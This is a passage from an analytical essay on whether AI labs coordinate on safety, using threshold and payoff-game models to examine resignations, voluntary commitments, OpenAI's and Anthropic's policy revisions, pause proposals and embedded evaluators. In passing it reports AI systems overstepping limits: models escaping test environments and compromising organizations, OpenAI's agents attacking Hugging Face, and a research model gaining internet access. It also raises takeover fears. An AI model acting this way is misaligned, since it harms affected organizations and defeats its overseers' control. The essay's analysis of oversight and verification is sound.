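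Politicians did respond. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament had proposed banning "out-of-control" development. But some apparent responses had other causes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation that week, but it concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Within days, several chief executives backed slower development, but they too had been under pressure from more than one source.

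The post may have spread widely because the public had turned against the industry. Lichtenberg cites three polling and tracking organizations that found opinion on data centers moving from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build data centers rapidly. However, 77% were worried about electricity rates, and people can oppose data centers for that reason without believing that AI will kill everyone. These polls are evidence that people were ready to hear bad news about AI companies, but only weak evidence that they already shared Coxon's fear.

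Recent incidents explain more of the interest in that fear. One was the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had also announced that summer that its models had escaped test environments, and by Newton's account they had compromised at least three organizations. Sharma had resigned before any of this was known. When Coxon warned about losing control of AI, readers could think of examples, which is how an availability cascade usually begins.

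In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so, and few people outside the field noticed. His reply to Coxon made much the same point and drew 41 million views. He was more senior by then and was replying to a post that was already spreading, but the difference in attention suggests that the audience had changed more than his argument had.

Support from current employees also set the episode apart. Leike and Sharma had spoken out as they were leaving, and a company can describe departing employees as disgruntled or poorly informed. That is harder when the head of alignment, who still works there, agrees. But the support can't explain why the post began to spread, since the colleagues were reacting to it.

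Chance must have played some part too. In the music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another, and social media posts depend even more on who shares them first. Coxon also had help from the Wall Street Journal, which published an exclusive on his resignation alongside the post, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. The incidents and the change in public mood probably made it likely that some insider's warning would spread widely that autumn, but they don't explain why it was Coxon's. A researcher who resigns hoping for the same effect is relying on luck as well as on the strength of the argument.

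### The case for staying

Employees who stay can keep pressing their employer, and evidence suggests that some have succeeded. Curi reports that researchers say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. After some researchers publicly criticized a political group that supports the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to donate another $25 million to it. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

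AI researchers have influence because few people can do their work, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep such people. Hirschman had made a similar point about organizations in general, that voice works best when managers know the people complaining could leave. Someone who resigns can no longer use that threat, though their colleagues may still be able to.

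But the evidence of influence is mixed. OpenAI attributed its policy positions mainly to how quickly its technology was advancing, and executives had their own reasons to adapt as political opposition to AI grew. News of OpenAI's October firings broke the day before Curi's article. Curi read the firings as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, although OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking out.

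The worked example shows what a potential first mover has to weigh. Suppose the employee with threshold 1 thinks there is a 50% chance of a shock. If she stays, the expected number of people who speak is five, because all ten will if the shock comes and nobody will otherwise. If she resigns publicly, her colleagues may count it as two acts, in which case nine of them speak, or they may ignore it, in which case nobody speaks even after a shock. Let p be the chance that they count it as two. Resigning leads more people to speak on average if

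9p > 5,

or if p is above about 56%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a well-known researcher with a clear complaint may do more good by leaving, while someone whose departure few would notice may do more by staying.

People who favor leaving reply that staying has drawbacks the example omits. An employee who stays usually keeps helping to build the systems they fear, and their presence can reassure recruits and the public that the lab is run carefully. They may also fall into Thomson's effectiveness trap, always saving their influence for a more important occasion.

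Waiting may also be riskier than it used to be. A researcher who had recently left a top AI company told CNN that staff would lose bargaining power as AI learned to improve itself, because models could then replace many of them. If so, threatening to resign and complaining from inside will both become less effective, which is a reason to use either one soon.

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing with their leaders in late November, according to an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen interviews and summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). Some feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and some wanted to halt all new training. Because the sources were anonymous, a colleague reading the report could learn that others were worried but not whom to join.

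## Do labs follow one another into and out of commitments?

Lab leaders often point to their rivals to explain why they can't slow down alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

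A lab that reasons this way may have a threshold, or it may prefer to keep racing however many rivals hold back.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to race or to hold back by delaying a model until its safeguards are ready. The tables use invented numbers to show how much a lab values each result. In an assurance game, a lab prefers to hold back if its rival does.

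| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab prefers to race whatever its rival does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 5 | 2 |

The two games differ only in the value to a lab of racing while its rival holds back. That value is 3 if the lab thinks the lead isn't worth the added danger, and 5 if it thinks it is. In both games, the labs do better holding back together (4 each) than racing together (2 each).

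Let p be the chance, in the lab's estimate, that its rival will hold back. In the assurance game, holding back is the better choice if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

or p > 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the right-hand side becomes 5p + 2(1 − p), which is greater than 4p even when p is 1.

The same calculation works for a group if p stands for the share of rivals holding back. With five labs in an assurance game, each will hold back once three of the other four do. If all five are already holding back, none would want to stop. But if they start out racing, each waits for three others to hold back first, so they all keep racing.

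A government can solve this problem by bringing the labs together to make their promises at the same time. If the labs are in an assurance game and trust one another's promises, the promises should last without enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would still have a reason to break its promise afterward.

Much of what labs say and do would look the same in either game. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a law that bound everyone, since it prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 2. It might promise to stop if others did, because it would not have to act on the promise until then. Easy precautions are weak evidence too, because a lab may adopt them without caring what its rivals do. The best evidence would be how a lab responds when several others have visibly adopted a demanding precaution that no law requires. A lab in an assurance game would adopt it too, while a lab in a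 prisoner's dilemma would use the time the others spent on it to get ahead.

### Who joined, and who chose the date

The main rounds of commitments up to mid-2026 were not much like this test, because governments set the timing of most of them.

| Date | Commitment | Companies | Who set the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | White House |
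| September 2023 | White House, second group | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | White House |
| September 2023 | First frontier safety policy | Anthropic | The company |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | British and South Korean governments |
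| July 2024 | White House, third group | Apple | White House and Apple |
| July–August 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | About two dozen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused | European Commission |

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments announced them together, so none was publicly following another. The eight that joined in September may have been waiting for the leading labs, or the White House may have approached them later. The White House also changed the terms. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it would have placed almost no obligations on a company behind the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Apple signed ten months later, after launching Apple Intelligence. The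 number of signers had not changed in the meantime, so the launch explains Apple's decision better than a threshold does.

Frontier safety policies are better evidence that labs follow one another. In these policies, companies say which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what precautions they will take if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later with a test version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its policy, and write that many modeled theirs on Anthropic's.

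OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written safety policies even if Anthropic had not, because the labs had heard the idea from the same people. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, worked with the evaluator METR in 2023 to develop such policies and pitch them to companies, as he recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). The British government also asked leading labs that autumn to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park.

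Most of the other labs had a deadline, because the signers at Seoul had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in the first half of that month, though xAI's was a draft. The summit determined the timing as a common shock, whereas in a cascade each lab's date would have depended on the others'. Still, Anthropic's example had probably influenced what the governments asked for.

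Legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, whether or not they signed the EU code. Signing gave them a recognized way to show that they were complying, so its value depended mainly on the law and only a little on who else had signed.

Meta had joined the White House and Seoul commitments, which carried no penalties, but it announced on July 18 that it would not sign the EU code, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. OpenAI had already said that it would sign. By August 1, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed too, and Meta still had not. If Meta had a threshold, signatures from five of its largest competitors were not enough to reach it. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, which suggests that it judged each chapter on its content instead of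 counting signatures.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

If labs were in an assurance game, they should have kept promises that they all made together. The most detailed test is Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored all 16 signers. The eight White House commitments cover:

- testing models by trying to make them misbehave, known as red-teaming
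- sharing information about risks
- protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated content
- reporting publicly on models' abilities and limits
- researching risks to society
- using AI to address major social problems

Wang and her co-authors divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, they split the promise about weights into cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

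The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Earlier signers generally scored higher.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% |

One possible explanation, from threshold models, is that the companies that joined last cared least about the promises and signed because others had. But Apple had only five months before the scoring ended, while both earlier groups had more than 15. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Six of its seven members also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to have been enough for a high score.

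Companies did worst at protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic reported having an insider-threat program. The average score for rewarding outside reports of flaws was 34%. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated content, but it is inflated because companies that made no image, video or audio models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

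A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence, and companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some may have protected their model weights well without disclosing how. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

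The scores don't compare companies' conduct before and after signing, so we can't use them to determine which game the labs were in. OpenAI might have earned most of its 25 points without making any promise. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good marketing. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review, on the first anniversary of the commitments, found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting.

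Poor disclosure hinders labs as well as researchers. A lab willing to protect its model weights once three rivals do can't act on that threshold if it doesn't know what its rivals have done. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence counts as success, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public reports that outsiders can verify. Following this advice would help labs respond to one another if they wanted to.

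Some companies also did not follow through on their Seoul commitments. Williams and Freund count 12 companies, including Anthropic, that had published frontier safety policies by early 2026. Even if all 12 were among the original 16 signers, four signers had still not published one a year after the deadline.

### How commitments can unravel

If a lab adopts a precaution because other labs have, it may drop the precaution when they drop it. Suppose five labs have promised to delay dangerous models. Lab A will keep its promise only while all four others keep theirs. Lab B needs three others, Lab C two and Lab D one. Lab E would keep its promise even if no other lab did.

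If Lab A drops out for reasons of its own, Lab B still has the three others it needs, and nobody else leaves. If Lab E drops out instead, Lab A leaves because it no longer has four others. Lab B then has only two others, so it leaves too, followed by Labs C and D. Losing the most committed lab does the most damage because all the others were relying on it.

In practice, labs watch what rivals release as well as what they promise, and some have written that into their policies.

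### OpenAI's 2025 clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a section called "Marginal risk". It concerns a rival that might develop or release a system with dangerous capabilities without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It sets itself three conditions:

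- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change
- its safeguards must remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it must share information to support this claim

OpenAI's reason was that a careless rival would raise the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI achieves less by refusing the same request. In the payoff tables, holding back is worth less when a rival races.

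OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the clause slightly differently from the framework itself. It mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework, a rival that has only developed one could be enough to trigger the clause. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised to keep safeguards "at a level more protective", but didn't specify that this meant more protective than the rival's.

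Suppose we could grade safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's were at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still satisfy the third condition. The main protection against so large a drop is the requirement not to raise overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that requirement.

Small increases in risk can add up when labs judge each new model only by the risk it adds. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this approach from measuring risk against a fixed historical standard. Suppose five labs in turn each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so each lab can call its own contribution too small to matter, even though together they have added a full percentage point.

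Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued more broadly that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it was too vague about how sure OpenAI had to be of its safeguards. In OpenAI's favor, the clause requires it to acknowledge any change publicly, so it can't comply and still lower its standards quietly, as a company without such a clause might.

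### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic had an escape clause from the beginning, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger levels without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its clause six months later and may have been following Anthropic. But METR had recommended this kind of flexibility in 2023, in the post that introduced the idea of such policies, so once again both companies could have taken it from the same source.

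The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, went further by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as its own commitments. Stronger measures, such as protecting model weights from theft by the most capable governments, became recommendations to the industry. An appendix explains how Anthropic will respond to its competitors.

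| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed while its lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it has done so |
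| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises come unusually close to written thresholds. Anthropic will adopt a safeguard that is easy to copy if one rival has it. It will delay if all of its relevant rivals are also careful, or if none is close enough to threaten its lead. It made no promise to delay if it was level with several competitors and only some of them were careful, which may be the most likely situation. If every lab adopted the same rule and none was clearly ahead, they could all wait indefinitely for one another to go first.

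The bar for a "highly capable" model is also high. The model would have to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its starting position. It used to begin with demanding safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to the same behavior if Anthropic had perfect information, but it admits that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in. Doubt about rivals, which used to be a reason to keep strong safeguards, is now a reason not to add them.

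### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason for it that doesn't depend on rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to stop work, perhaps for years, if it found that a model had reached a very dangerous level. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached that level, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls so far, but the old policy gave it a reason not to find danger. The new policy removes some of that reason and requires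 regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

He credited the old policy with making Anthropic better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because everyone in the company knew that this was a public goal. He thought ambitious but achievable goals could still have this effect without a threat to stop development.

Many readers objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would prevent the company from backing out later. He argued that if the promise had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have stated that directly in the policy. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible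 for giving the impression of a binding commitment, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

The dispute over trust also matters for the threshold model because a lab that hears a rival promise to hold back has to estimate p, the chance that the rival will do so. If the lab with the strongest reputation for safety can rewrite its promise when it becomes hard to keep, other labs have reason to lower their estimates for every lab. In the assurance game above, a fall in p from 70% to 60% would make a lab race. Karnofsky would reply that p was already low. He did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, and he preferred to admit this before the time came to slow down.

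Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another lab's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". But the temptation to take advantage of another player's restraint is already part of a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison would fail if those companies preferred racing even to a pause by everyone, perhaps because a pause would keep them in second place. They would then reject even an enforceable agreement, unless a government imposed it. Karnofsky's personal explanation differs here from Anthropic's official one, since he wrote that he did not see the race as a coordination problem.

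Other critics accepted that no lab could pause alone but thought Anthropic should have drawn a different conclusion. One commenter argued that political will depends partly on what lab leaders tell the public, so Anthropic should have been "screaming from the rooftops" for help. Williams and Freund agreed that the collective action problem was real and thought Anthropic was pushing less for stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for. They viewed the revision negatively at first and then more positively, mainly because of the new risk reports. They still considered it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks.

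They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. This is the unraveling that would begin with Lab E. OpenAI, at least, kept its framework. In a separate 2026 document showing how it met new legal requirements, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices beyond what the law required.

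California's SB 53 now makes it less likely that labs will abandon their commitments entirely, because it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But labs write their own frameworks and can revise them if they publish their reasons, so they could still follow one another toward weaker precautions without breaking the law.

Anthropic took a small step in the other direction. In April it added that it might pause even in situations its appendix did not cover, and by July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications. They left the decision to pause with the company and did not restore the old promise.

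### Anthropic's call for an option to pause

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause frontier AI development, according to Axios. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might become able to design their own successors. They argued that an option to slow development, or to halt it for a while, would be valuable because it would give safety research and society time to catch up.

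Anthropic also said that if that option existed, it expected to slow down or pause as long as its closest rivals did the same and others could verify it. This is a loosely defined threshold, because Anthropic did not name the rivals or say whether one holdout would be enough to change its mind. It also stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. It did say that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

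Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which lab was in front. This is consistent with Anthropic's February revision, which dropped its promises to stop alone but kept a promise to match its competitors if all of them were careful. Critics who wanted Anthropic to pause first had no more reason to be satisfied in June than in February.

The emphasis on verification is the most important part of the proposal, because verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose all the labs agree to pause and one considers cheating. It gets 5 if nobody notices. If the others notice, they start racing again and it gets only 2. Let d be the chance that they notice. Cheating is worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, while honest restraint is worth 4. The lab will keep to the agreement if

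5 − 3d < 4,

or if d is greater than one third. The inspectors don't have to catch every cheat, but they do have to catch this one before it has gained a lasting lead.

Verifying that labs have paused may be difficult. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab which secretly continued "could inherit the lead". They cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but added that such verification systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the scale of AI's computing infrastructure complicates efforts to monitor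 or enforce a slowdown.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma could have made the same offer, knowing nobody was likely to meet its conditions soon. The offer would be stronger evidence of a real threshold if Anthropic spent heavily on verification and let outsiders inspect its own training first. In June, Anthropic promised research, discussions with other companies and unspecified actions to help build the necessary systems.

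OpenAI had published a different position the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* quotes OpenAI's view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. Since a lab in either game could want rules that bind everyone, that view doesn't show whether OpenAI would have joined a voluntary pause. Seven weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support the kind of tools Anthropic had said a pause would need.

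## What happened after lab leaders backed slower development in September 2026?

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of four rival labs said publicly, within nine hours of one another, that AI development should slow down. Over the next twelve weeks, two of the labs arranged for outside evaluators to work inside them, and one delayed a training run even though no incident had forced it to. All four companies also signed an accord at the White House, along with Meta and Nvidia. None of these steps included an agreement on how much to slow down.

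### Four statements in nine hours

The times in the table come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| Time (Eastern) | Leader | Statement | Earlier public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier" | His company called for an option to pause in June |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown |
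| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Suggested in July that the pace might have to be controlled |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was right, but "the details need working through" | Had supported having the ability to slow down |

Musk's reply was the most surprising. He had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, before he announced xAI, but SpaceX was conspicuously absent from the July employee statement.

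Musk, Altman and Hassabis were all answering Amodei and named him or his essay, so he clearly influenced what they said and when. The order of the statements fits a cascade, and each leader could see the earlier ones, but nothing they wrote suggests that Altman needed Musk to go first, or that Hassabis needed Musk and Altman to. The order shows only that Musk's threshold was at most one, Altman's at most two and Hassabis's at most three, and all three could have been zero.

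Before the essay appeared, Altman had told Fortune, in an interview recorded on Friday and released on Saturday, that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis had taken a position by July, when a signer's comment on *Pacing the Frontier* listed him among the leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down.

The same events could have prompted all four leaders to speak that weekend, since each had reason to do so whatever the others did. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days earlier. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) lists other news from that week, including a second cyberattack by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's disclosure that Iran had used its model to target American warships. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep the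 chamber in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

The companies that did not join in offer a rough comparison. Berkowitz found no similar change of position among Chinese labs, which could read the essay but did not have to worry about Congress. This fits political pressure better than imitation, though Chinese labs also had little reason to follow a man who wanted to keep them behind. Political pressure alone does not explain why Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not among the four, since Meta faced the same Congress as the other American labs.

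The leaders may also have talked beforehand. Mikita Balesni had been working at OpenAI on commitments spanning several companies, so some private channels probably existed. If Amodei showed his rivals a draft, they could have decided in a quite different order from the one in which they posted.

### What Anthropic promised alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier lab should treat as if it were its own failure. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet.

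He used "pacing" to mean that labs would keep training models but take long enough to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

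His plan had three parts, and Anthropic promised to carry out only one of them regardless of what others did. It would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. The second part, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would require the other labs in democratic countries to take part. It would also need some government help, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. For the third part, the United States and its allies would have to negotiate agreements with authoritarian governments.

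Anthropic was a first mover on evaluators. But Amodei did not say how many rivals would have to slow down for Anthropic to do the same, so its threshold for slowing down remained as loosely defined as it had been in June.

He did write that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed "will pull ahead". This limit creates a difficulty for his plan, because he also believed that "an extra year or two" to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is eight months, American labs could slow by eight months at most, even if all of them joined. To gain even one extra year, they would need at least four more months from somewhere else.

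The limit also makes agreement among the American labs harder, because they have to agree on how large the lead is. If Anthropic estimates it at ten months and OpenAI at four, OpenAI will stop holding back after four months, and Anthropic may then do the same.

The extra time could come from a deal with China or from a wider lead over it. Amodei ranked possible deals by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. To widen the lead, he favors restricting exports of advanced chips.

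In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that a slowdown no longer than the American lead would not be enough. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. The group would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Pausing first is meant to change China's estimate of p, the chance that its rival will hold back. Amodei worries instead that China would take advantage of American restraint.

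### Evaluators with badges and laptops

Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of one lab publicly following another that autumn. Amodei promised them on September 12, and within days Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News reported that under Amodei's proposal the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

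| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | The groups publish independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gave METR deep access, while its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI gave four groups access with agreed limits. Four groups may notice problems that one would miss, but the limits can keep all four from seeing the same problem.

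OpenAI had its own reasons to admit METR. It had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and its October firings had led to accusations that it was punishing people for talking to outsiders. Admitting METR was an obvious way to answer those accusations. Anthropic's example may have influenced the form of OpenAI's arrangement more than the decision to have one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up essay published on November 30, describes another way labs copy one another. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said this. If he is right, employees can influence labs by choosing where to work, without signing anything, and a lab may adopt a precaution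 to win recruits even if it doesn't care how many rivals have adopted it.

His account is secondhand evidence about his rivals' motives, and he has an interest in the conclusion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) added that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care. That would be preference falsification, though Mowshowitz thought the effects were usually good.

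The evaluators could help sustain any later slowdown by telling each lab what its rivals are doing. In the earlier example of labs that had agreed to pause, a lab would keep to the agreement if the chance of others noticing it cheat was above one third. Suppose embedded evaluators would notice 60% of secret training runs. If they can report what they find, labs would keep to the agreement. If redactions and delays keep half of those findings from rivals until it is too late to respond, the chance falls to 30%, which is below the threshold, and a lab would again do better by cheating.

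In early November, METR published an assessment of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. That reason is plausible, but it would apply to almost any detailed evidence that a lab was going too fast. METR was still free to criticize Anthropic, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

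Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power, so a lab can carry on even after METR publishes a damaging report.

When Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord, they made a promise about outside evaluation that leaves much more room for interpretation than a commitment to give badges and laptops to six named colleagues of a critic.

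### Two kinds of pause

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice around this time, but neither halt was the slowdown Altman had endorsed. On August 18, before the essay, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn from rewards. A broader halt began on September 20, eight days after Altman's post. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, then resumed with no live internet access during frontier training.

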